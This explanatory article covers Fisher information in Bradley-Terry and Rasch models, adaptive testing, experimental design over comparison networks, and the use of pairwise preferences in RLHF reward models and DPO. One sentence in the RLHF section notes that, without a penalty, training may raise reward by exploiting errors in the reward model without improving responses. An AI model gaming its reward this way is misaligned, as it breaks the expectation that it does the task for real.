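# Fisher information in Bradley-Terry and Rasch models, and why near-even comparisons say most about latent preferences

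## Hidden scores and the two models that estimate them

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of comparisons between two items. Each item, such as a chess player, a wine or a chatbot reply, has a hidden score, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, applies the same formula to a person attempting a test question. Statisticians use both models to estimate the hidden scores from results, such as who won or which questions a pupil got right. AI developers now do this with human judgements of language-model responses, because the scores can serve as a training target.

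Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely an observation can fix an unknown quantity, is largest in both models when the contest is even. People who pay for human judgements often conclude that they should spend their budget on pairs whose outcome is close to a coin toss. Whether this follows depends partly on what the two models assume.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Call the scores of two items s₁ and s₂, and the score difference d = s₁ − s₂. The win probability p, the probability that a judge picks the first item, is then

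p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) also gives the older form, in which each item has a positive strength w and p = w₁/(w₁ + w₂). The two forms agree if the score is the logarithm of the strength. In both, the odds of a win, p/(1 − p), equal e^d, so the lead d is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits.

| Score difference d (logits) | Odds for the first item | Win probability p |
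|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 0.953 |

Negative differences mirror positive ones, so an item one logit behind wins with probability 0.269. The response curve, the function that turns a score difference into a win probability, flattens as the gap grows, so the first logit of lead adds 23 percentage points to the win probability and the third adds only 7. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, with one logit equal to about 174 points.

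The logistic curve is an assumption, and L. L. Thurstone's older model of comparison uses the normal distribution instead. With the logistic curve, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, a property that Hamilton and his co-authors trace to I. J. Good. If judges prefer A to B at 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, then under the model they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Judges may still occasionally produce a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), but the model makes that circle exactly as likely as its reverse, so it does not fit someone whose preferences really are circular.

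Ernst Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, devised the Bradley-Terry model to rate chess players and published it in 1929 (Hamilton and his co-authors date it to 1928). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In his later review of the field, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley named food technology, marketing research and sport as the main uses of such comparisons. Later users have applied the model to journal citations, animal behaviour and the choice of fonts.

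### Estimating the scores

Comparisons, however many, can determine only the differences between scores, because adding 5 to every score leaves every difference and every win probability unchanged. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention. An analyst can fix one item's score at zero or make all the scores sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) compares the usual choices.

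We estimate score differences by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose judges compare two items ten times and pick the first item seven times. If p is the probability of picking the first item, the probability of that exact sequence of answers is p⁷(1 − p)³. Statisticians call this function of p the likelihood, and they usually work with its logarithm, 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the score difference is therefore log(7/3), or about 0.85 logits.

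That estimate is not very precise. One more win would have moved it to 1.39, and one fewer would have moved it to 0.41. The standard error measures this imprecision. It is the standard deviation the estimate would show if someone could repeat the whole exercise many times with fresh answers. An experimenter can reduce the standard error by collecting more comparisons or choosing better ones.

With many items, the log-likelihood is the sum, over all answers, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. At its maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The model can also compare items that judges never compared directly. If A beats B in six of eight comparisons and B beats C in four of six, the estimated differences are log 3 and log 2, which puts A ahead of C by log 6, or 1.79 logits. The model then predicts that A would win 86%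 of comparisons with C. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the assumption that odds multiply.

If the first item wins all ten comparisons, the estimate does not exist, because the likelihood keeps rising as d grows. A gap of five logits fits the record well, and a gap of fifty fits it even better. Wu and colleagues state the general condition for the estimate to exist, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957 for the strength form of the model. However the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. Comparing only very unequal items can easily break this condition.

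The choice of zero point also affects the standard errors, which can mislead readers of published scores. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance for the estimated scores. If a reference item is fixed at zero instead, each score is a difference from that item, so a poorly measured reference makes all the other scores look uncertain. The standard error of the difference between two items is the same under either rule, and the comparisons only provide information about differences.

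### The Rasch model and its link to Bradley-Terry

Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, presented his model in a book of 1960 and in a paper he read at Berkeley that year, *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961). The model treats a test question as an opponent. A person has an ability a, a question (testers call it an item) has a difficulty b, and the person answers correctly with probability

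P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of success, and a person two logits above it succeeds 88% of the time. The formula is the same as Bradley-Terry's, with a person and an item in place of two contestants. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, therefore describe Rasch as a special case of Bradley-Terry with two groups of contestants and comparisons only between the groups. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.bradley_terry* (2026), from a software package for measuring language models, instead describes Bradley-Terry in terms of Rasch, as "mathematically equivalent to Rasch" with a second contestant in place of the test item.

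A second link goes deeper, since it turns ordinary test answers into comparisons between items. Take one person with ability a and two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂, and assume that the two answers are independent once a, b₁ and b₂ are fixed. The person can split the items in two ways:

P(first right, second wrong) = e^(a − b₁) / D

P(first wrong, second right) = e^(a − b₂) / D

where D = (1 + e^(a − b₁))(1 + e^(a − b₂)) in both lines. Now suppose that the person got exactly one of the two right. The probability that the second item was the one they missed is the first line divided by the sum of the two lines. D cancels, and so does the factor e^a, which leaves

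P(second item missed, given exactly one right) = e^(−b₁) / (e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₂ − b₁))).

This is a Bradley-Terry comparison in which the harder item tends to "win", the score difference is b₂ − b₁, and the person's ability no longer appears. Andrich's 1978 paper, *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, compares this result with the practice of asking people to compare two items directly. The way the experimenter puts the question removes the person's own level from a direct comparison, whereas in a test the algebra removes it. Andrich quotes Thurstone on a judge of handwriting who is in a generous mood and thinks a little better of both specimens, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

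*Georg Rasch 1901-1980*, an obituary in *Psychometrika*, presents both the model and this use of conditional probabilities as advances. Rasch wanted comparisons between items not to depend on which people took the test. He called this property specific objectivity, and the Munich statistician Tutz considers it the model's strength. A tester doesn't need to assume anything about how ability is distributed in the population.

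Ability still affects how often a person's answers provide a useful comparison, which requires getting exactly one of the two items right. Let the difficulties be 0 and 1. A person of ability 0 splits the items this way half the time, and a person of ability 3 does so only about 16% of the time, mostly because they get both right. When either person splits them, the probability that they missed the harder item is 0.731. Yang and Ma prove a lower bound on the frequency of splits, which falls as the widest gap between a person's ability and an item's difficulty grows. A test that is far too easy for a class therefore yields few comparisons between its questions, although those comparisons are sound.

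When one person answers many items, the comparisons A–B and A–C both use that person's answer to A, so they are not independent and the simple likelihood no longer applies. Yang and Ma avoid this by randomly splitting each person's answers into separate pairs, using each answer at most once. A single split loses some information, which they recover by repeating the random split and averaging the results. In their simulations, the average over enough splits matched or slightly beat a method that uses every possible pair.

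### Comparisons in AI alignment

A language model trained only to continue text or imitate good examples can still give unhelpful or unsafe answers. A common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and say which is better, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second response.

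Developers treat such a choice as a Bradley-Terry comparison in which a response's score is its reward. They then fit a reward model by maximizing the same log-likelihood as before. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Most responses appear only once, unlike chess players, who play repeatedly, so the model must use features of the prompt and response to predict scores for text that no annotator has seen.

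In the last stage, the developers train the language model to produce responses with higher reward. They subtract a penalty from the reward for moving far from the starting model, because otherwise training may raise the reward through errors in the reward model without improving the responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the penalized training problem has a known solution. If q₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to a response y, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best new model gives it a probability q(y) proportional to q₀(y) × e^(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives

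reward of y = β log(q(y)/q₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels, as the arbitrary zero of the scale did earlier. This leaves a formula for d in terms of the language model's probabilities, and developers can train the model directly to make the annotators' choices likely. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO drops the reward model but still assumes a single score per response and the Bradley-Terry curve.

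In their standard form, both routes also assume that all annotators share one set of scores. An annotator who is equally generous to every answer causes no problem, because the generosity cancels when one score is subtracted from another, as it did with Thurstone's judge. But if one annotator prefers short answers and others prefer long ones, they disagree about the score differences themselves, and that disagreement does not cancel.

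Human judgements are expensive, and the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of responses. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, and ten thousand such prompts make 1.2 million. No developer will pay for all of them, so someone has to choose which pairs to compare. Liu and colleagues treat this choice as a problem of experimental design. Educational researchers faced it earlier in comparative judgement, where examiners rank pupils' work by comparing pieces two at a time. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes adaptive schemes, including the Swiss system of chess tournaments, that pair pieces of similar strength so that each comparison yields more information. If a developer already knows that two responses are three logits apart, an annotator will pick the better one about 19 times in 20, and the developer will usually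 learn little from paying for the comparison.

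## The information in a single comparison

An annotator who picks the better response 19 times in 20 still gives the developer some information about the size of the gap between the two responses. Fisher information measures how much. For one Bradley-Terry comparison, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given item wins. It is largest when the two items are evenly matched.

### Deriving p(1 − p)

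Let y = 1 if the judge picks the first item and y = 0 if the judge picks the second. The log-likelihood of that one answer is

ℓ(d) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Under the Bradley-Terry model log p − log(1 − p) = d, and log(1 − p) = −log(1 + e^d). Substituting both gives

ℓ(d) = y d − log(1 + e^d).

The slope of this function with respect to d is

dℓ/dd = y − e^d/(1 + e^d) = y − p.

The slope is therefore the answer (1 if the judge picks the first item, 0 if the second) minus the predicted probability p. If p = 0.9 and the judge picks the first item, the slope is 0.1, which is weak evidence for a larger d. If the judge picks the second item, the slope is −0.9, which is strong evidence for a smaller d.

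Fisher information is the variance of this slope when d has its true value. The slope equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so its average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. Its variance is then the average of its square:

I(d) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.99, an upset produces a slope of −0.99, but on average only one answer in a hundred is an upset, and the rest produce a slope of 0.01. The average squared slope is 0.0099. At p = 0.5, every answer produces a slope of either 0.5 or −0.5, so the average squared slope is 0.25.

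The second derivative leads to the same place. Differentiating y − p once more removes y and leaves

d²ℓ/dd² = −p(1 − p).

The other standard definition of Fisher information is the negative expected curvature of the log-likelihood, and the two definitions agree for any well-behaved model. In the Bradley-Terry model, unlike models with most other response curves, the curvature is the same whichever item the judge picks, so no averaging is needed.

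A sharply curved log-likelihood falls quickly on either side of its peak, so the data are strong evidence against nearby values of d. If 100 answers split 50 to 50, the estimate is d = 0, and moving d by 0.4 logits makes those answers about seven times less probable. If they split 99 to 1, the estimate is 4.60 logits, and raising d by 0.4 makes them only 7% less probable.

Since p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², the information is at most 1/4, and it reaches that value only at p = 1/2, where d = 0.

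### How many comparisons a given precision takes

Information from independent answers adds up, so n comparisons of the same pair carry n p(1 − p). The Cramér-Rao bound connects this total to precision. For any unbiased estimate of d, meaning one whose average over repeated experiments equals the true d,

variance ≥ 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

To prove the bound, let T be the estimate and S the slope of the log-likelihood of all n comparisons. Because T is unbiased, its average equals d, so the derivative of that average with respect to d is 1. The derivative of a record's probability is that probability times S, so the derivative of T's average is also the average of T × S, which must therefore be 1. Since S averages zero, this is the covariance of T and S. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, and the variance of S is n p(1 − p), so the variance of T is at least 1/(n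 p(1 − p)).

Taken strictly, the bound applies to an estimate that nobody can construct here. The average of any estimate based on n answers is a polynomial in p, and the log-odds are not a polynomial, so no estimate of d from a fixed number of answers is exactly unbiased. The bound is useful because the maximum-likelihood estimate comes close to it when n is large. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, a paper on choosing comparisons for reward models, use this large-sample result: the estimate is approximately normal around the true value, with the inverse of the information as its variance. The standard error is then

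SE = 1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

For the judges who picked the first item seven times in ten, the estimate was 0.85 logits. Its standard error was 1/√(10 × 0.21) = 0.69 logits, almost as large as the estimate.

Linacre (2000), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, gives a standard error of 0.2 logits as a typical target for a test that adapts to the person taking it. Setting SE = 0.2 and solving for the number of answers gives n = 25/(p(1 − p)).

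| Win probability p | Score difference d (logits) | Information per answer | Share of the maximum | Comparisons for SE = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.2400 | 96% | 104 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.2100 | 84% | 119 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.1600 | 64% | 156 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.0900 | 36% | 278 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 19% | 526 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 4% | about 2,525 |

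The information curve is very flat near its peak. A pair's information falls short of the maximum by a fraction (2p − 1)², which is 1% for a 55:45 pair and 4% for a 60:40 pair. The information halves only at about 85:15, a gap of nearly 1.8 logits. A rough guess at p is therefore good enough for choosing pairs by this measure, since avoiding 99:1 pairs gains a great deal and separating 60:40 pairs from 50:50 ones gains almost nothing.

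Near-even pairs need the fewest comparisons to measure the difference d to a fixed precision, but they need many to establish which item is better. Suppose we want the estimated difference to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual requirement for 95% confidence. If the true difference is 1 logit, we need about 20 comparisons. If it is 0.1 logits, we need about 1,540, even though each answer carries more information, because the standard error has to be ten times smaller. Linacre (2006), in *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, gives similar figures for pass-fail decisions. With perfectly matched questions, an examiner needs 16 questions if the candidate's estimated ability is one logit from the pass mark and 1,537 if it is a tenth of a logit away.

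### When every answer agrees

The standard error formula relies on there being enough answers of both kinds, and a lopsided pair may produce far too few of one kind. With p = 0.99 and twenty answers, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that all twenty favour the first item, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate infinite. The formula gives a standard error of 2.25 logits, which misleadingly suggests an estimate that is poor but usable.

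In the remaining 18% of cases, the estimate is still far from the true difference of 4.60 logits. A single upset gives a record of 19 to 1 and an estimate of log 19, or 2.94 logits, which is the largest finite estimate twenty answers can produce. Further upsets lower it. For an evenly matched pair, by contrast, twenty answers all agree in only about two of every million experiments.

A 20–0 record still gives a lower bound on the difference between two items, though no upper bound. If p were below 0.86, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that the first item leads by at least 1.8 logits. That may be enough for a developer who only needs to know which response is better.

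Test designers have had the same problem with pupils who answer everything correctly. Linacre's 2000 memorandum describes a test for nursing students, designed by Halkitis, that starts each student with two imaginary answers, one right and one wrong, to questions of average difficulty. If the student's first fifteen real answers are all right or all wrong, the test ends and the student receives the maximum or minimum mark. Otherwise, the program discards the imaginary answers and continues.

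We could treat a pair of items similarly by adding one imaginary win for each side. A record of 20 to 0 becomes 21 to 1, and the estimate becomes log 21, or 3.04 logits. Adding two imaginary wins for each side would make it log 11, or 2.40. Both estimates are finite, but they differ by more than half a logit because of how many imaginary wins we added. With a record of 10 to 10, the same additions would not change the estimate.

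### Why the least predictable answer is the most informative

At p = 0.5, nobody can predict the judge's answer better than a coin toss, and the variance of the answer, p(1 − p), is at its maximum. The noisiest comparison is also the most informative, which is odd because we normally expect noisier readings to be worse.

Noise is only half of the matter, though. A reading also has to respond to the quantity we want to measure. In general, the information in a yes-or-no answer about d is

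I(d) = (slope of the response curve)² / (variance of the answer).

The slope of the response curve is the rate at which p changes as d changes. For the logistic curve this slope happens to equal p(1 − p), the same expression as the variance, so

I(d) = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 reduces both the variance of the answer and the slope of the curve by a factor of about 25. The lower variance increases the information, but the slope enters squared, so the numerator falls by a factor of about 640 and the information falls by a factor of about 25 overall.

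The first item should win 50 of 100 comparisons at d = 0 and about 60 at d = 0.4. Chance typically moves the count by 5, so the two predictions are nearly two standard deviations apart. At large d, the win probability barely changes with d. The item should win 99.0 of 100 comparisons at d = 4.6 and 99.3 at d = 5.0. That difference is a third of a win, while chance typically moves the count by about 1.

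Shen and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is the variance of the comparison result, and they compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. On the Elo scale, a gap of 800 points corresponds to p = 0.99. But variance alone does not make a comparison informative, because the equality of information and variance depends on judges following the Bradley-Terry curve. A judge who ignores both responses and tosses a coin gives answers with the maximum variance of 1/4 but no information, since the probability of each answer stays at one half however far apart the scores are.

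The ranking of pairs also reverses if we want to know something other than d. Suppose we only want the win probability itself, as a bookmaker might. The slope of p with respect to p is 1, so the information becomes

I(p) = 1 / (p(1 − p)).

This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 4, and it rises to about 101 at p = 0.99. The same hundred answers illustrate both results:

| True win probability | Standard error of p | Standard error of d |
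|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 percentage points | 0.20 logits |
| 0.90 | 3.0 percentage points | 0.33 logits |
| 0.99 | 1.0 percentage point | 1.01 logits |

The two columns describe identical data. Near p = 0.99 a large range of score differences corresponds to a tiny range of win probabilities, so we can know p very well and d hardly at all. (At the bottom of the table the standard error of d is itself rough, since a hundred answers will all agree 37% of the time.)

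Which column matters depends on the purpose. Predicting how often judges will prefer one particular response to another should take few judgments when the pair is lopsided and the most when it is even. Placing items on a common scale, to predict comparisons that nobody has made, requires score differences. Near-even comparisons are the most informative only for this second purpose.

### Questions that match the person

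For a single pair, the difference d is fixed, and p(1 − p) only determines how many answers we need to estimate it. We have a choice when several possible comparisons would give information about the same unknown. The simplest case is educational testing, where we want to estimate one pupil's ability and can choose among questions whose difficulties we already know from earlier pupils' answers.

In the Rasch model, the probability P of a correct answer has the same form as p, with ability minus difficulty in place of d. The derivation therefore carries over line by line, and the information that a question gives about a person's ability is P(1 − P). Testers call it item information. Over a whole test the information is the sum over the questions,

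I = P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂) + …,

and the standard error of the person's ability is 1/√I.

A fixed test therefore measures some people more precisely than others. Suppose a test has 40 questions, all of difficulty 0. A person of ability 0 has an even chance on each, so the total information is 10 and the standard error is 0.32 logits. For a person of ability 2 the standard error is 0.49. For a person of ability 3 it is 0.74, more than twice as large as for the person of ability 0, although both answered the same questions. In *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Weiss (2011) criticizes conventional tests built from questions of average difficulty because their scores are less precise for people further from the average.

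Adaptive tests address the problem by choosing questions to suit the person. Alfred Binet did this by hand in his intelligence tests of 1905, giving harder groups of questions after successes and easier ones after failures. A computer can adjust after every answer, revising its estimate of the person's ability and then picking an unused question of about that difficulty.

Benjamin Wright's simple version, which Linacre also sets out in the 2000 memorandum, needs almost no computation. After the Lth answer, the program raises the target difficulty by 2/L logits if the answer was right and lowers it by 2/L if it was wrong. Starting from difficulty 0, a pupil who gets the first question right, the second wrong and the third right would be given questions of difficulty 2, then 1, then about 1.67, if the stock contains them. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the final estimate is the average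 difficulty of the questions plus log(R/W), and its standard error is √(L/(RW)). This is the earlier formula with the observed success rate R/L in place of p. Fifty right and fifty wrong answers give a standard error of 0.2.

An adaptive test starts before the test-taker's ability is known, so some early questions will be poorly matched to it. Eggen and Verschoor (2004), in *Optimal Testing With Easy or Difficult Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect by simulating 4,000 test-takers, who each answered 40 questions from a bank of 300 Rasch questions. Perfect matching would have given a standard error of 0.316 logits. Choosing the most informative question at the current ability estimate gave 0.328, and choosing questions at random gave 0.383. The adaptive test came within 4% of the ideal despite the early mismatches, partly because the information curve is flat near its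 peak, so a moderate mismatch loses little information.

### The price of easier questions

On a perfectly matched test, everyone gets about half the questions wrong, including able pupils who are used to scoring over 90%. *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* (Kimura, 2017) reports that many people feel discouraged after such tests, which can reduce their motivation to learn. Some testing agencies therefore choose easier questions that people answer correctly 60%, 70% or 80% of the time.

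There is little evidence that easier questions improve scores. Lunz and Bergstrom (1994), in *An Empirical Study of Computerized Adaptive Test Administration Conditions*, randomly assigned medical technology students to different versions of an adaptive test and found that the targeted difficulty had no significant effect on their performance. The main argument for easier questions is that they improve the experience of taking the test, which a designer can weigh against the extra length.

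In theory, a test with success probability P needs 1/4 ÷ [P(1 − P)] times as many questions as one with a 50% success rate to reach the same precision. That means 4% more questions at a 60% success rate, 19% more at 70%, 56% more at 80% and 178% more at 90%. Published estimates have not always agreed. The 2000 memorandum estimated an increase of only 10 to 20% for questions about one logit easier than the person's ability. The formula gives 27% for one logit, at which people succeed 73% of the time, and an 80% success rate needs questions nearly 1.4 logits easier. Linacre's 2006 note agrees with the formula: about 5% more questions at a 60% success rate, 20% more at 70%, 60% more at 80%, and almost three times as many at 90%. Halkitis's nursing test used a smaller offset, with the first five questions half a logit easier than the student's estimated ability and the rest exactly matched. Exact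 matching needs 6% fewer questions than the half-logit offset for the same precision, which also agrees with the formula.

Eggen and Verschoor measured this loss in two simulations, by counting how many chosen questions were as informative as 30 questions drawn at random from the same bank. The first simulation used the set of 300 Rasch questions as its bank, and the second used 3,000 questions spread evenly over a range of difficulties.

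| Target success rate | Extra questions by the formula | Questions needed, bank of 300 | Success rate reached | Questions needed, bank of 3,000 | Success rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 22 | 50% | 11 | 50% |
| 60% | 4% | 23 | 58% | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | 19% | 25 | 65% | 13 | 70% |
| 80% | 56% | 30 | 71% | 17 | 80% |
| 90% | 178% | 37 | 75% | 29 | 89% |

In the large bank, the increase in the number of questions closely matches the formula, allowing for rounding to whole questions. Going from 11 questions to 17 is a 55% increase, and going from 11 to 29 is a 164% increase. In the small bank, an 80% target appears to require only 36% more questions, but the simulated test-takers averaged only 71% correct because the bank had too few very easy questions, especially for the least able. Even so, adapting the test gave no benefit at the 80% target, since 30 chosen questions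 were worth no more than 30 random ones.

These simulations confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether real pupils behave as the Rasch model predicts, because the computer generated every answer from that model. *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception* (2021), published in the Cambridge assessment journal *Research Matters*, warns that people often estimate the gains from adaptive tests with reliability figures that already assume the model is correct.

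In the same study by Eggen and Verschoor, choosing even contests worked much less well than choosing the most informative questions when the questions differed in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A question with discrimination a has information a²P(1 − P), so doubling its discrimination quadruples its information at the same success rate. With another bank of 300 questions, the program needed 22 questions to match 30 random ones when it chose those with predicted success rates nearest to 50%. When it chose the questions with the most information, it needed 10. Both rules produced success rates of about 50%, but the first needed 12 more questions because it did not account for discrimination.

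Eggen and Verschoor then made the test easier without that loss by having the program choose the question that would be most informative for someone slightly less able than the person taking the test. This kept sharp questions in use, and a sharp question that was somewhat too easy gave far more information than a blunt one matched to the person's ability. With a nominal target of 70% correct, the test needed 11 questions, only one more than the minimum, although the actual success rate was 61%.

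## Several items at once

An adaptive test has only one unknown, the ability of the person taking it, but in a ranking of chess players, essays or language models, every score is unknown. Each comparison gives information about the scores of the two items compared, and indirectly about every item that has been compared with either of them. The value of a comparison therefore depends on which other comparisons are made, as well as on p(1 − p).

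### The information matrix as a network

With several unknowns, Fisher information becomes a square table of numbers, the information matrix. Suppose a judge compares items i and j. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to s_i is y − p, as before. Since d = s_i − s_j, the slope with respect to s_j is the same number with the opposite sign. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variance of each slope, and the other entries hold the covariances between slopes. One comparison therefore adds p(1 − p) to the diagonal entries of i and j, and −p(1 − p) to the two entries where i and j meet. After n comparisons of the pair, the total is

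W_ij = n p(1 − p).

For three items A, B and C, the information matrix is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | W_AB + W_AC | −W_AB | −W_AC |
| B | −W_AB | W_AB + W_BC | −W_BC |
| C | −W_AC | −W_BC | W_AC + W_BC |

This matrix is the Laplacian of a network in which each item is a point, each pair that judges have compared is a link, and W is the weight of the link. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) uses the Laplacian to work out which comparisons are best.

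Every row of the Fisher information matrix sums to zero because adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change any win probability, so the full matrix has no inverse. To get variances, an analyst fixes one item's score at zero, deletes that item's row and column, and inverts the remaining matrix.

A quicker method works for small networks. Variances add along a chain of links. If judges compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the estimate of the A–C difference is the sum of two independent estimates, so its variance is 1/W_AB + 1/W_BC. When separate routes connect the same two items, the information from each route adds. Variances therefore combine in the same way as electrical resistances in series and in parallel.

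Earlier, A beat B in six of eight comparisons and B beat C in four of six, which put A ahead of C by 1.79 logits. The estimated win probabilities are 0.75 and 0.67, so the weights are 8 × 0.1875 = 1.5 and 6 × 0.222 = 1.33. The variance of the A–C difference is 1/1.5 + 1/1.33 = 1.42, and its standard error is 1.19 logits. The prediction that A would win 86% of comparisons with C is very rough, since one standard error either way gives a range of 65% to 95%. If the judges also compared A with C ten times and the results agreed with the prediction, the direct link would have a weight of 1.22. Adding this to the weight of the chain through B, 1/1.42 = 0.71, gives 1.93, which lowers the standard error to 0.72.

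### Why the network must be connected

Suppose judges compare essays from two schools, but only with others from the same school. They could make a million comparisons within each school without learning which school writes better, because raising every score in the first school by 5 logits leaves every within-school win probability unchanged. The reduced matrix, left after deleting a row and column, then has a determinant of zero, so it has no inverse and some of the variances are infinite.

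Even in a connected network, an estimate exists only if the results meet Ford's condition, which requires that however the items are split into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, simulated how often random pairing meets this condition. With 100 equally good items and about ten comparisons per item, no estimate existed in 70% of runs. Each item had about a 1 in 80 chance of winning or losing all its comparisons, so at least one of the 100 usually did. When the strongest item was ten times as strong as the weakest, a gap of 2.3 logits, the failure rate rose to 96%. With about 21 comparisons per item, the failure rate was 0.3% for equally good items and 7% for the unequal ones.

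Once enough comparisons connect the items, indirect evidence about a pair can greatly outweigh direct evidence. Suppose judges compare every pair of 100 equally good items once. The single comparison of A with B would by itself give their difference a standard error of 2 logits. But the judges also compare both A and B with each of the other 98 items, and including those comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.28.

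In a network this dense, the variance of the estimated difference between A and B is close to 1/V_A + 1/V_B, where V_A and V_B are the total weights of the links at A and at B. In *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, Simons and Yao (1999) used this kind of approximation to prove that the estimates become accurate and approximately normal as the number of items grows, provided that every pair is compared equally often and the strengths are not too spread out. Han and colleagues extended the result to networks in which most pairs are never compared. In their simulations with 500 equally strong items and about 56 comparisons per item, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true difference in 94.5% to 94.9% of runs.

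### Three items and a fixed budget

Suppose a bottom, a middle and a top item have scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, and we can make N comparisons. The middle item beats the bottom one 82% of the time, and the top item beats the middle one equally often. Each comparison between neighbours gives 0.149 units of information. The top item beats the bottom one 95% of the time, so comparing them gives only 0.045 units.

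If we only want to estimate the gap between the top and bottom items, we can use all N comparisons on that pair, which gives a variance of 1/(0.0452 N) = 22.1/N. We can also compare each of them with the middle item, using N/2 comparisons per pair. Each of those two gaps then has a variance of 2/(0.149 N) = 13.4/N, so the variance for the full gap is their sum, 26.8/N. The direct comparison is better, even though it uses the most lopsided pair.

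Each link in the chain gets only half the comparisons, and the error variances of the two links add up. The chain's comparisons must therefore be four times as informative as the direct ones to break even, and here they are only 3.3 times as informative. With the middle item halfway between the other two, the chain becomes better than direct comparison when the gap between top and bottom exceeds about 3.3 logits, which is a win probability of 0.965 for the top item. Mixing the two methods doesn't help, because the mixture's information is a weighted average of what each would give alone.

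If we want all three scores, we need a way to summarize several variances in one number. Two criteria are common:

- A D-optimal design has the largest determinant of the reduced information matrix. The volume of the joint confidence region for the scores is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant, so the D-optimal design makes that region as small as possible.
- An A-optimal design has the smallest average variance of the estimated scores.

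A design sets the share of comparisons that each pair of items gets. The choice of zero point does not affect the D-optimal design, but it can affect the A-optimal one. If the scores sum to zero, their average variance is proportional to the average variance of the differences between all pairs, so an A-optimal design minimizes both. If a reference item is fixed at zero instead, an A-optimal design minimizes the average variance of only the differences from that item.

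Röttger and colleagues compute the determinant with a nineteenth-century theorem of Kirchhoff's about networks. We list every set of links that joins all the items without forming a loop, multiply the weights within each set, and add up the products. For three items this gives

determinant = W_AB W_BC + W_AB W_AC + W_AC W_BC.

The table compares four designs for the items with scores 0, 1.5 and 3.

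| How the N comparisons are divided | Variance of the top–bottom difference | Average variance of the three differences | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on top–bottom | 22.1/N | infinite | 0 |
| Half on each pair of neighbours (the chain) | 26.8/N | 17.9/N | 0.0056 N² |
| A third on each pair | 25.1/N | 19.2/N | 0.0040 N² |
| Half on top–bottom, half on middle–bottom | 44.3/N | 38.5/N | 0.0017 N² |

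The best design for estimating the top–bottom difference gives no information about the middle item's score. For estimating all three scores, the chain is the best of the four designs by both criteria. If only two of the three pairs can be compared, the chain has the larger determinant whatever the spacing, because the only alternative is to replace one neighbouring pair with the top–bottom pair. In this example, that alternative needs 82% more comparisons to reach the chain's determinant, and an equal split over all three pairs needs 18% more.

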